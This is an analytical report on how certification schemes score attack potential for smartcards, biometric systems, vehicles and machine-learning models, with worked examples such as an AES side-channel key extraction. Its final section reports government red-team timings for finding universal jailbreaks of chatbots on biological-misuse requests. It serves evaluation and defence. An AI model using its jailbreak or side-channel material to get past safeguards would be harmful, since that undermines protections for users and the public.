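The final score is 26, so the product resists a Moderate attacker. If the developer had given the same open samples to every customer under a non-disclosure agreement, the samples would score 2 instead of 5, and the total with the open sample would be 24. The product would then resist only an Enhanced-Basic attacker. The level a product meets can therefore depend on how the developer stores and distributes test samples.

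ENISA expects the two totals to be close and asks for further analysis if they are not. The first total is difficult to estimate because it concerns work that nobody has done. If evaluators underestimate how much the open sample helped them, they may fail a product that no real attacker could break.

If the attack would be impossible without the special sample, it is rated "not practical" as long as the sample is not public and the developer formally states that users cannot access the same function on products in the field. If the developer later withdraws that statement, the laboratory has to reassess the product.

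### Practising on a sibling product

An attacker may not need to steal an open sample if they can buy a product that is nearly as useful. A *sibling product* shares features with the target but has fewer active protections, or more functions that an attacker can use. The attacker can practise on it before attacking the target.

When a laboratory uses a feature of an open sample, the developer must therefore analyse whether products in the field offer the same feature. If one does, evaluators adjust the points for the open sample. A product that anyone can buy still scores 2, the value for "restricted", if people do not generally know that it can replace the open sample. Those points cover the effort of finding the product and working out how to use it. In the example above, such a product would lower the total from 26 to 24. If its usefulness were public knowledge, it would score 0 and the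 total would be 22.

Researchers at NinjaLab used this approach on the YubiKey 5 Series, small devices that people use to log in to websites. They found an open card, the Feitian A22, with a chip similar to the YubiKey's. On that card they studied how the chip's maker, Infineon, implemented digital signatures, found a weakness and designed an attack. They then showed that the attack worked on a YubiKey 5Ci. The weakness went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. Points for sibling products don't help in such a case, because evaluators can score only the attacks they have found.

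Kondziela (2025) recounts in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* how a second team later reproduced the attack. These were different people working from a published description, which is close to what ENISA means by exploitation. But the team came from the hardware security practice of NCC Group, a security company, so its work doesn't show that a merely proficient attacker could have done the same.

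### Extracting an AES key, step by step

*Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015) scores an attack that extracts a complete AES key from a secure element, a chip that stores secrets. AES is a widely used encryption standard. The attack uses *side-channel analysis*, which infers secrets from physical traces such as the electricity a chip consumes. In the statistical version, the attacker records these traces over many encryptions and finds which guesses at the key best match them.

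| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than 1 month: 3 | Less than 1 day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Score | 17 | 9 |

The total is 26 points, and the values are the same in today's table. The product resists a Moderate attacker, which would satisfy AVA_VAN.4, but it fails AVA_VAN.5, which requires 31 points.

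Most of the difficulty is in identifying the attack, which takes an expert's skill and critical information about the chip. A second attacker who repeats it needs neither, and can extract the key from another chip in less than a day. Only the equipment is the same kind in both phases.

To pass level 5, the developer has to make the attack 5 points harder. Making it slower to repeat could achieve this. If extracting each key took more than a month, time in exploitation would score 8 instead of 3, raising the total to 31. Making the attack slower to find would add only 3 points, even if identification took more than four months.

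The result also assumes that each chip has its own key. If all chips shared one key, the 9 points for exploitation would disappear and the total would be 17. The product would then resist only a Basic attacker, even though the first attacker had done the same work.

Other examples have a similar balance between the phases. Schröder's *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards* presents ratings from the industry's expert group, using an older set of points. A power analysis attack scored 17 for identification and 10 for exploitation, a total of 27, and an attack that taps the signal lines inside a chip scored 13 + 10 = 23. Thiebeauld's attack also scored 17 for identification, but it required critical information (6 points), whereas the power analysis required only knowledge of the card's commands (2 points) and used an open sample (4 points). In all three examples, exploitation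 scores 9 or 10, so the totals differ almost entirely because of identification. These are teaching examples, and real evaluations may vary more.

### The same attack in the general table

Thiebeauld did not score the attack with the general table. The calculation below does, using the same description of the attack and the current Common Criteria values.

If both phases together take between two weeks and a month, time scores 4 points. The expert adds 6, critical information 11 and specialised equipment 4, which makes 25 before any points for access. The window of opportunity is open to interpretation:

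| How evaluators see the access | Points for access | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, because the attacker owns the chips | 0 | 25 |
| Easy, counting only the day spent on the victim's chip | 1 | 26 |
| Moderate, counting the weeks of work on other chips too | 4 | 29 |

All three totals are in the top band, which starts at 25, so the attack is "beyond High" and the product would meet AVA_VAN.5. Under the smartcard table, the attack's total is about as high, at 26, but the same product fails that level.

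Identification scores 17 points in the smartcard table, 8 fewer than the 25 it scores in the general table before access is counted. Knowledge accounts for 5 of those 8 points, because critical information is worth 6 points instead of 11. Exploitation adds 9 points, for a total of 26. But the threshold for level 5 is 6 points higher in the smartcard table, and the second attacker's work is too easy to earn the extra points.

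Critical information has such a large effect because the general table counts the highest requirement anywhere in the attack, even if only the first attacker has to meet it. If the first attacker could also manage with public information, the general total would fall to between 14 and 18, enough for level 3. The smartcard total would fall to 20, enough only for levels 1 and 2. The smartcard table would still be stricter, but the product would fail at level 5 under both.

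The pass under the general table is also uncertain. Thiebeauld's "less than a month" could mean ten days, which would score 2 points for time instead of 4. The total would then be 23 with unlimited access or 24 with easy access, and the product would fail level 5 under this table too. The score for knowledge is also debatable. ENISA equates critical information in the smartcard table with critical information in the general one, but in the general manual the term covers only what a few individuals know. In the smartcard table, whole teams may have critical information. If evaluators rated the knowledge "sensitive" for that reason, the original totals would fall by 4 points, to 21, 22 and 25, and only the last would pass.

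For a real smartcard, the result from the smartcard table applies, because that table replaces the general one for these products. This result also seems more sensible here, since once the script is available, a proficient person can extract the key from a chip in less than a day with equipment that can be bought.

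## Keeping scores consistent between laboratories and over time

Under the general table, the chip in Thiebeauld's AES example could pass or fail level 5 depending on whether the attack took ten days or three weeks. Two laboratories could easily estimate that time differently, and developers would then have a reason to choose the more generous laboratory. Certification schemes try to prevent this with a procedure for settling disputes and with reference material that all laboratories use.

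### How the parties settle a score

The laboratory proposes the score and justifies each value in its report, including those it only estimated. The developer can challenge the calculation before certification. The laboratory, the developer and the certification body then discuss it, and if they can't agree, the certification body decides. ENISA prescribes this procedure for both smartcards and hardware in protective casings.

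Extrapolated times are open to challenge. An evaluator might measure how much a chip leaks in two weeks, then calculate that recovering the whole key would take five months. If the developer disputes an extrapolation that has a solid basis, the laboratory must run extra tests and inform the certification body, and it can't drop tests of other attacks to make time.

The right to challenge probably corrects errors in only one direction. A developer wants attacks on its product to score high, so it will object to a score that seems too low and keep quiet about one that seems too high. The certification body has to catch scores that are too high itself. As one safeguard, GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), a guide to evaluating chips for connected devices, requires a laboratory to carry out the test if its analysis puts an attack just above the pass mark.

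### What the laboratories share

The expert group that Merle represented in 2006 is now called JHAS and still maintains the smartcard table. According to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, it also advises on how to interpret the ratings, and the group's director works for the chip maker STMicroelectronics. Developers therefore work with laboratories and certification bodies to set the scale that laboratories apply to the developers' products.

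The group's experts also compiled a catalogue of attacks, which ENISA includes in its smartcard document. The catalogue covers attacks such as cutting into the chip, disabling its sensors, disturbing its calculations, measuring its power use and breaking the separation between applications. Evaluators must consider every attack in the catalogue but carry out only the relevant ones, which they choose with the certification body's agreement. They also look for attacks that aren't listed.

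The public catalogue only outlines the attacks, but laboratories can get detailed descriptions and reference ratings from the certification bodies. They can then compare a new attack with one that others have already scored, though outsiders can't check those comparisons. The public examples that Schröder presented use theoretical designs, partly to protect the hardware developers, and evaluators still have to test the real product.

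ENISA's guideline of about three person-months of testing for a new chip also makes scores more comparable, because a laboratory that stops after one month is more likely to miss the easiest attack. Laboratories can depart from the guideline if they give the certification body a reason.

For equipment, ENISA uses the purchase price, new or refurbished, as the main criterion:

| Purchase price | Category | Examples | Points for identification + exploitation |
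|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €10,000 | Standard | Low-end oscilloscope, high-end graphics card | 1 + 2 |
| €10,000 to €200,000 | Specialised | High-end oscilloscope, high-end laser workstation | 3 + 4 |
| Over €200,000 | Bespoke | High-end focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire a chip | 5 + 6 |

Evaluators can agree on a price much more easily than on whether equipment is "readily available", but price limits make scores jump. If both phases of an attack need the same instrument, the attack scores 4 points more when the instrument costs €11,000 than when it costs €9,000. Evaluators can still consider other factors, such as whether an attacker could rent the equipment.

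Rules for counting time remove some other disagreements. For hardware in protective casings, ENISA defines a day as 8 hours of work, a week as 40 and a month as 180. When a computer works unattended, evaluators divide the running time by three, so five days and nights of calculation count as one working week. For attacks that depend on luck, such as guessing a password, GlobalPlatform tells evaluators to use the time that gives the attacker a 50% chance of success. Under this rule, the attack on the six-digit login would count as the average of 52 days rather than the full 105.

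### How scores age

A score describes an attack at one moment, and most later changes make the attack easier. The certification body also sets a date when points for inventing a technique expire. Under the EU scheme, the certification bodies harmonise that date because otherwise the same attack could score differently in two countries.

The AES attack shows how much difference this could make. It scored 26 points in the smartcard table, which is enough for AVA_VAN.4. The changes below are hypothetical, but each follows from the scoring rules.

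| What changes | New values | Total | The chip resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | As originally scored | 26 | Moderate |
| The technique becomes established, so a proficient person can prepare the attack within a week | Identification: expertise 5 → 2, time 3 → 2 | 22 | Enhanced-Basic |
| The measuring equipment falls below €10,000 | Equipment 3 → 1 and 4 → 2 | 18 | Basic |
| Someone publishes a script that contains the critical design information | Identification: knowledge 6 → 0 | 12 | No rating |

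The chip is the same in every row. Its certificate would still name the original level until somebody reassessed it.

The score for a given chip tends to fall over time, but the score for the latest generation can rise as well as fall, because new products may have better defences. GlobalPlatform recalls that an attacker could once make an unprotected chip skip a security check with the sparker from a gas fire. Chip designers now routinely build in circuits that monitor power and frequency, so the attack requires specialised equipment, though still only what a well-equipped home workshop might have.

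### What AI assistance changes

AI can make a score outdated sooner because it affects both the time and the expertise needed for an attack. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities on its own. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites this as part of a change in how quickly vulnerabilities are found. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, has built an AI system for penetration testing and is adding AI to its other services.

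*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) estimates how AI affects attackers. Human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, judged what AI systems' scores on two hacking benchmarks imply for real attacks. In a simulation that combined their answers, AI made attacks faster, more effective and able to reach more targets. These results are informed estimates about cyberattacks in general, not timings of attacks on certified products.

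People in the certification industry have started to discuss the problem. *Common Criteria in 2026*, by the testing company QIMA, argues that AI-assisted discovery and better testing tools make attacks easier for moderately capable attackers. ICCC's announcement of a conference talk, *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), asks whether it still makes sense to certify products in the same way, and proposes adapting the present roles and processes instead of replacing them.

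None of the scoring tables has a row for AI, but evaluators could account for it using the existing rows. ENISA already counts cloud and online services as equipment, so an AI subscription that costs less than €10,000 would be standard equipment. AI would affect the other rows more. For example, the 21-point attack from the general table took an expert a month. If AI let a proficient person carry it out in two weeks, the score would drop by 3 points for expertise and 2 for time, to 16, and the product would no longer meet AVA_VAN.4.

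Evaluators would also have to decide which AI model to assume attackers can use. ENISA wants the score to reflect how difficult an attack is for people outside the laboratory. Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public, so an attack that depended on it was harder for most outsiders than for anyone with access. That would change as soon as a comparable model went on sale, so readers would need to know the date and the assumed model to interpret the score.

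Laboratories can use AI too, which might let them find easier attacks in the same three person-months. Their results must also be reproducible, and ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026), an announcement of a talk by an evaluation laboratory, gives this as a reason to check carefully where AI tools help and where they fall short.

### Tables for other products

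Consistent scoring within one industry doesn't make its scores comparable with another's. ENISA's table for hardware in protective casings, such as payment terminals, also separates identification from exploitation but uses its own points and bands. PSA Certified, the scheme for connected-device chips, takes its points directly from the smartcard table but leaves out open samples and a few of the highest steps.

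| | Smartcards | Protective casings | PSA Certified chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, identification + exploitation | 5 + 4 | 2 + 3 | 5 + 4 |
| More than a month, identification + exploitation | 5 + 8 | 5 + 7 | 5 + 8 |
| Access | Number of samples | Number of samples, how functional they are, and window of opportunity | Number of samples |
| Lowest score an attack may have at the top level | 31 | 35 | 25 |

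The value for expertise in the middle column may be low because attackers open these casings with drills, solvents and soldering irons. ENISA warns evaluators not to underestimate a patient person with good hand-eye coordination. The table also keeps window of opportunity as a factor, which makes sense for a payment terminal in a shop.

At level 2, a PSA Certified chip must resist every attack that scores up to 15 points. The limit rises to 20 at level 3 and 24 at level 4. These numbers match the smartcard bands, but the two schemes define some terms differently, so level 4 corresponds only roughly to resisting a Moderate attacker. For smartcards, information is "sensitive" if only certain teams at the developer have it. GlobalPlatform uses the word for information that an attacker can obtain only by improper means, such as deceiving employees, or by exhaustive reverse engineering.

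GlobalPlatform's worked examples show how close a score can fall to a limit. In one, an expert finds the right moment to disturb a chip so that it accepts unauthorised software, and a proficient attacker repeats this on each target within a day. The attack scores 20 in total, so a level 3 chip has to resist it, but one more point would put the attack out of scope.

In the next example, the attacker must disturb the chip twice, and exploitation takes up to a week. GlobalPlatform gives 6 points for that week, although its own table gives 4, so it prints a total of 23 instead of 21. Both totals put the attack beyond level 3 and within level 4, so the error doesn't change the outcome. But laboratories are supposed to copy these examples, and an error of 2 points in the first one would have changed its outcome.

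#### Software that attackers can reach remotely

O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, explains in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that the smartcard table is a poor fit for software. Evaluators use it for products it was never meant for because there are few other accepted methods. The table gives points for samples and packaging, which hardly matter in a remote attack. Phones and similar devices usually have individual keys, so extracting one key breaks only one device. A method that works remotely on all the devices is far more serious. However, their makers can often fix a flaw with an update, which is difficult or impossible for many smartcards.

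O'Donoghue's example is an attack that combines four vulnerabilities to reach the protected area of a phone's processor, where the phone keeps its most sensitive data. O'Donoghue rates each vulnerability at 6 to 8 points for identification, assuming an expert with standard equipment who needs a week or a month. Under the current smartcard table, the same assumptions give 8 or 9 points.

O'Donoghue gives no total for the whole attack, but the table allows a rough estimate. If each vulnerability takes a month and the expert uses only public information, the combined time scores 5 or 6 points, the expert 5 and standard equipment 1. If a layman can then run the finished program in under an hour, exploitation adds 2 points for equipment. The total is 13 or 14, so the product gets no rating.

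That seems harsh for four months of expert work, especially as O'Donoghue notes that successful remote attacks of this kind are rare in the field. It is less harsh if the program can break millions of phones within a day, but that depends on how quickly the manufacturer distributes an update, and the table has no factor for update speed.

GlobalPlatform's experts are working on levels designed for software:

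- Resistance to *low* attacks covers obvious flaws that someone with little knowledge of the target can find in a limited time with public tools.
- Resistance to *medium* attacks covers flaws that require a good understanding of the software and tools that the attacker has written or adapted.
- Resistance to *advanced* attacks covers flaws that take high expertise and significant time.

The experts also want to separate general skill in analysing software from experience with a particular developer's products. They have not settled whether the score should include conditions such as a victim having to open a file, which make an attack less likely to succeed but don't necessarily make it more work. The experts list AI agents as a new topic under the time an attack takes.

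### Whether raters agree

The best test of these rules would be to have several laboratories score the same attack and compare the results. Published studies that do this for attack potential are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Raters choose a value for each of eight characteristics, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, and a formula turns these values into a score.

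Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. They divided the participants into two groups and gave each group written descriptions of four vulnerabilities. The choices often differed:

- For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% classed the attack as coming over a network and 30% as local.
- For a web page with malicious code stored in it, 58% decided that the victim has to do something for the attack to work, and 42% that the victim does not.
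- When asked whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component, participants split about 60 to 40 on all five flaws for which the researchers analysed this question. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, agreement was below 0.1.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, mixed with two new ones. Of these people, 68% changed their severity rating for at least one of the repeated vulnerabilities, and 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (about 43%) differed from the originals. The descriptions were the same, so much of the disagreement between raters may come from individuals rating the same vulnerability differently at different times.

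Participants who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, but those who consulted the official documentation during their assessments did better. About 30% of participants had never read it. This is a good argument for detailed guidance like ENISA's, as long as evaluators consult it.

Disagreement over attack potential scores is probably lower than these figures. Wunder and colleagues chose characteristics that experts had called problematic. CVSS users typically spend about five minutes on an assessment, while Common Criteria evaluators work on a product for months and have to defend each value. On the other hand, the researchers told participants which flaws to rate, whereas laboratories also have to find the attacks. Two laboratories could give the same score to every attack they both found and still reach different verdicts because one missed the easiest attack.

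Evaluators suspect that they score vulnerabilities differently from one another. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026) needed a set of vulnerabilities with attack potential scores from the laboratory at Italy's national cybersecurity agency, where they work. They used only one evaluator's cases, because different evaluators might have interpreted the factors differently.

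#### Estimating attack potential from CVSS

Malacario and colleagues wanted to know whether a CVSS rating could predict attack potential. More than 40,000 new vulnerabilities received public identifiers in 2024, and scoring each one that might affect a certified product takes a lot of work. Most already have a CVSS rating, so evaluators could use an automatic conversion to identify which ones the assumed attacker could exploit.

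The two systems measure different things. A CVSS score rises with the damage a flaw can cause and with how easy it is to exploit. Attack potential rises with difficulty and ignores damage. Malacario and colleagues therefore used only the part of CVSS that describes how easy exploitation is:

*x* = 8.22 × *attack vector* × *attack complexity* × *privileges required* × *user interaction*.

Each term is a number that CVSS assigns to the rater's choice. The result ranges from about 0.12 for the hardest attacks to 3.89 for the easiest. The researchers matched these extremes to 24 and 0 points in the general Common Criteria table and drew a straight line between them:

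*estimated attack potential* = 24.77 − 6.37*x*.

For example, a high-complexity attack over a network that requires no privileges and no action by the victim has *x* = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.22. The estimate is about 10.6 points, in the Enhanced-Basic band.

The line predicted the right band for 12 of 20 vulnerabilities. It put four too low and four too high. A line fitted statistically to the same data also got 12 right, but it could never predict the High band. Random guessing among four bands would get about 5 right, so the CVSS rating contains useful information. However, 20 cases from one evaluator are too few to say how much.

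Overestimates seem to be the more serious error, although the paper treats them as the milder one. If the formula rates an attack as High when it is really Moderate, evaluators of an AVA_VAN.4 product could dismiss a flaw that the assumed attacker can exploit. An underestimate only leads them to examine a flaw that they could have ignored. The formula is therefore not ready to be used for dismissing flaws, but it could help evaluators choose which to examine first.

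## Attacker-effort scores for biometric and other machine-learning systems

Evaluators already score attacks on some products that learn from data, mainly fingerprint and face recognition systems. Such a system compares a new image of a person with a stored one and accepts the person if the similarity between the images is above a threshold. Developers usually train the software on many examples instead of writing rules for what counts as similar. An attacker can try to pass as someone else by holding up a photo or wearing a mask. The standards call this a *presentation attack*.

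ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (ISO/IEC 19989, 2020) adapts the Common Criteria to these systems. The contents list from DIN, the German standards body, shows extra tasks for evaluators at AVA_VAN.3 and AVA_VAN.4. The standard also includes a factor missing from the general table, access to the biometric characteristic, which rates how hard it is to get the face image or fingerprint that the attacker wants to copy. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a European working draft that aligned its factors with the standard's, scores this access at 0 for a photo from social media and at 4 points in each phase for a sample that the attacker has to trick the victim into giving.

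For fakes, ISO/IEC separates functional tests, which have their own metrics, from vulnerability tests. Biometric iTC, a group that develops Common Criteria requirements for biometrics, makes the same separation in its toolbox for evaluators. The two kinds of test have different pass criteria. The toolbox also suggests a rating for each attack, which evaluators may change if they justify it.

### Why effort alone does not settle the verdict

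With a smartcard, evaluators can count a low success rate as extra attack time, since the attacker can usually keep trying. This often doesn't work for biometrics because a phone, for example, may require a PIN after five failures. An attacker whose fake works one time in ten will get into some phones and run out of attempts on the others.

A recogniser also makes some mistakes however well its developers train it. If a single accepted fake were enough to fail a product, few products would pass. The verdict therefore needs a permitted success rate as well as an effort level. Write *s(t)* for the success rate of attack type *t*. A product passes at effort level *L* with limit *m* if

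*s(t)* ≤ *m* for every attack type *t* that requires effort *L* or less.

Biometric testing has a metric that combines an error rate with attack potential. A list of terms on nlfnorm.cz, a Czech site about product standards, includes the "attack presentation classification error rate at the given attack potential".

Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014) explain in *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* that a success rate isn't enough by itself. A system that recognises 99% of all fakes may still be insecure, because one "golden fake" may be accepted every time. They wanted testers to report error rates and also rate the effort that successful attacks required.

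A further complication is that the developer can choose the threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more fakes but also rejects more genuine users. Tekampe and colleagues combine two of the error rates in one formula:

*combined rate* = *ω* × *share of fakes accepted* + (1 − *ω*) × *share of ordinary impostors accepted*.

Ordinary impostors are people who present their own face or finger. The weight *ω* lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how common or how costly fakes are. The researchers then averaged the weighted rate with the share of genuine users rejected, which any verdict has to include because a system could resist every fake by rejecting everybody. They compared four face recognition systems this way. One had the lowest error only when fakes were very rare, and another did better when fakes carried more weight.

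### The FIDO Alliance's levels

The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that develops ways to log in without passwords. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sorts attacks into three levels, shown here with examples for faces:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day | Up to a week | More than a week |
| Expertise | Layman | Proficient | One or more experts |
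| Equipment | Standard | Standard or specialised | Specialised or bespoke |
| What the attacker copies | Photo from social media | Video or high-quality photo | High-quality photo or 3D data |
| Example | Printed photo | Paper mask | Silicone mask |

An attack's level is the highest that any of its features reaches, not a sum of points, so an attack that takes a layman three days is in Level B. The levels leave out knowledge of the product and access to it, because product information is generally public and anyone can buy a sample. They also don't distinguish identification from exploitation.

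The levels are low by Common Criteria standards. In the general table, the hardest Level B attack would score 1 point for a week, 3 for a proficient attacker, 1 for easy access and 4 for specialised equipment. The total is 9, so a product vulnerable to such an attack would not meet even AVA_VAN.1. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the work of getting the victim's photo or fingerprint.

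#### Ten successes in 150 attempts

Laboratories test six types of attack from Level A, eight from Level B and none from Level C. For each type, they make fakes of 15 volunteers and present each fake 10 times, which gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total. For login devices, the lower certificate grades allow a success rate of 15% for each type, or at most 22 successes in 150 attempts. The higher grades allow 7%, or at most 10 successes. Systems that check people's identity remotely must stay within 7% for each type and 4% overall, or at most 84 successes in all 2,100 attempts.

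Suppose that a fake succeeds in exactly 10 of its 150 attempts, so the product passes the 7% limit. The 10 successes could have very different causes:

- If the fakes of all 15 volunteers work equally well, each attempt has a chance of about 6.7%. Remote identity checks must stop after five attempts, although laboratories switch this limit off for testing. The attacker's chance of getting in within five attempts is 1 − (140/150)⁵, or about 29%.
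- If all 10 successes come from one volunteer, the fake of that person works every time and the others never do. The attacker gets in at once against one person in 15, and has no chance against the rest.

In the second case, there is a golden fake for one victim, and the product still passes. If the volunteers are typical, about 67,000 of a bank's million customers would then have no protection from this type of fake.

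The 7% limit is hard to meet because it applies to each of the 14 types separately. If the true attack success rate were exactly 7% for every type and all attempts were independent, the product would pass the test for any one type about half the time, but would pass all 14 only about once in 10,000 evaluations. At a true rate of 3%, it would pass all 14 more than 90% of the time. FIDO therefore expects developers to aim well below the limit.

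The limit is the same for Levels A and B, which is hard to justify. Far more people can print a photo than make a good mask, so a 7% success rate seems worse for photo attacks than for mask attacks.

The measured rates may also be too favourable, because the laboratory has to send the developer its recipes for all the fakes well before the test, which a real attacker would not do. The developer can then prepare for exactly those fakes. Four of the eight Level B types must suit the technology of the particular product, but the test is still closer to a static attack than to an adaptive one.

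The levels also go out of date. FIDO added deepfake videos to the tests in 2023, and a video animated from a single photo with a cheap tool now belongs to Level A. FIDO expects to keep revising the levels as knowledge of the attacks spreads.

### Injected video

An attacker can also bypass the camera with an *injection attack*, which replaces the camera's data with another image or video, such as a deepfake during an online identity check. FIDO requires developers of remote identity checks to document their protections against this, and laboratories to check the documentation. It does not require laboratories to attempt the attack.

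CEN went further with CEN/TS 18099, which it published in 2024. The figures here come from the working draft of January 2024, and the final text may differ. CEN modelled the scoring on the smartcard method, with separate points for identification and exploitation, and the points for expertise and knowledge are the same as in the smartcard table. The draft has three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Attacks the laboratory tries | Time for the evaluation |
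|---|---|---|
| Basic | None; a statement of conformity is enough | Developer's self-assessment, or two to three days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | At least 10 types, with at least 2 ways of injecting data | 25 days |
| High | At least 10 types, with at least 2 ways of injecting data | At least 30 days |

As with smartcards, a single successful attack rated at or below the level of the evaluation fails the product. The draft applies an error rate only to genuine users. The laboratory performs at least 300 legitimate transactions, and CEN recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them.

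The permitted success rate for attacks within the level is zero. This makes some sense for injected video, because an attacker can resend the same file without losing quality. But the pass rule doesn't specify how many times evaluators should try each attack. If a deepfake gets through once in 200 attempts, a laboratory that tries it 10 times will probably pass the product, while one that tries it 1,000 times will almost certainly fail the product.

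ISO/IEC is preparing an international standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Its first draft (2025) builds on CEN's specification and renames the identification phase "discovery". In biometrics, "identification" already means finding one person among many.

### Vehicles

Carmakers use attack potential to estimate risk. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, lets analysts rate the feasibility of an attack with the same five factors as the general table. The easier the attack, the higher its feasibility rating. The analysts combine this rating with the harm the attack could do, and the manufacturer then decides whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk.

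The feasibility rating alone does not determine whether a product passes or fails. A manufacturer may accept an easy attack that does little harm but not a difficult one that disables the brakes. The rating is used as a measure of likelihood, but its five factors do not include the attacker's motivation, so a manufacturer could overestimate the risk of an easy attack that nobody has a reason to try.

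### Research scores for attacks on machine learning

Researchers have also proposed scores for attacks on machine-learning systems in general. The attacker manipulates a model's inputs or training data, or uses its answers to extract private data or copy the model.

In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), Bitton, Maman and colleagues based their score on expert judgment. They divided the features of an attack into four categories: what the attacker can access and knows, how complex the attack is, what harm it does, and how well it works. Eight experts in security and machine learning then compared the features in pairs. For example, they judged whether it is harder for an attacker to get data similar to the training data or to manipulate what a sensor records, and by how much. The researchers converted the answers into weights and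 calculated each attack's severity as a weighted average.

The experts considered access to the deployed model's file the hardest to obtain. They thought it was easier to learn about a model or its data than to gain access to them. The most severe attacks included those that need only the model's final decisions, such as repeatedly changing an input until the model misclassifies it. Attacks that corrupt the training data scored fairly low despite the harm they can do, because the attacker must be able to change that data.

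Bitton and colleagues checked the weights by measuring how far the experts agreed. Agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and they count anything above 0.6 as strong. But experts can agree and still be wrong about how hard an attack is, and the researchers did not compare the weights with the time or money that real attacks took. The score also combines effort with harm, so a buyer can't use it to tell which attackers a system would withstand.

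Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automated more of the process. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. The answers become values between 0 and 1 for conditions that an attack may need, such as the ability to change training data or to see how confident the model is in its answers. The software multiplies the values for each attack, so one impossible condition rules the attack out. It then rescales the results and calculates

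*likelihood* = *feasibility* × *success rate*.

Biometric evaluations also pair effort with success rate, but FIDO sets a limit on the success rate at each effort level, whereas FRAME multiplies the two to get a likelihood. A difficult attack that always works can therefore get the same likelihood as an easy one that rarely works. FRAME then multiplies the likelihood by the harm to get a risk score from 0 to 10.

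A language model extracted the success rates from published papers on similar systems. Its average accuracy was 0.8 on the 50 records that the researchers checked by hand. The rates may also be too high for ordinary attackers, since researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work.

Because of the rescaling, FRAME's scores can't be used as a pass mark for whether a system is secure enough. The most feasible attack on the list always gets a feasibility of 1 and the least feasible gets 0, even if every attack on the system is difficult. The scores can still help an owner decide which attack to deal with first.

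FRAME's method of accounting for defences also has a problem. In an example about a model that ranks product reviews, the highest-scoring attack has a risk of 5.984. After the owner retrains the model to resist such attacks, the success rate is 30%, and Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score by 0.3 to get 1.795. But the old score already includes the original success rate. If an attack worked half the time and retraining made no difference, this calculation would still halve the risk.

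The researchers tried FRAME on six real systems, including a malware filter for email and a controller for satellite beams. People who work on each system said whether they agreed with the five attacks FRAME ranked highest for it. Three experts in attacks on machine learning then discussed the results and gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. They had already seen FRAME's output, which may have influenced their ratings. A better test would have been to ask the experts for their own rankings before showing them FRAME's, or to have people attack the systems and record how long it took.

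The experts noticed that one measure of effort, the number of queries, was missing. They suggested asking about it because an attack that needs very many queries is less practical if someone is monitoring the system.

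## Measuring how long experts need to jailbreak a model

Bitton's and Shapira's teams scored attacks on machine-learning systems without timing anyone, but chatbot testers have started to record how long experts need to find a jailbreak. This figure matters to developers such as OpenAI, which accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model in 2026, OpenAI says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them.

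The same model can take ten minutes or several days to jailbreak, depending on who attacks it, what help they have and what they count as success, so a time in hours can't simply be copied into the "elapsed time" row of an attack potential table.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known measurements are in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The Institute, a UK government body, tests AI companies' safeguards in partnership with them. Its experts tried to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in each of two leading systems, released six months apart. They found one for the first system in 10 minutes, and it worked on 98% of requests. Finding one for the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and it worked on 89%.

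The Institute also made three comparisons that don't involve release dates. One is between models from two developers. The Institute reports that experts needed 30 minutes to jailbreak the weaker model. Davies gives about five hours for the stronger one in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the Institute's red team.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
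| Developer (both models recent, both attacked for biological misuse) | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
| Type of request (same model) | Not biological: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours | 30 |
| Access to the model | Anyone can download it: 20 minutes | Well-defended, available only through the developer: 5 hours | 15 |

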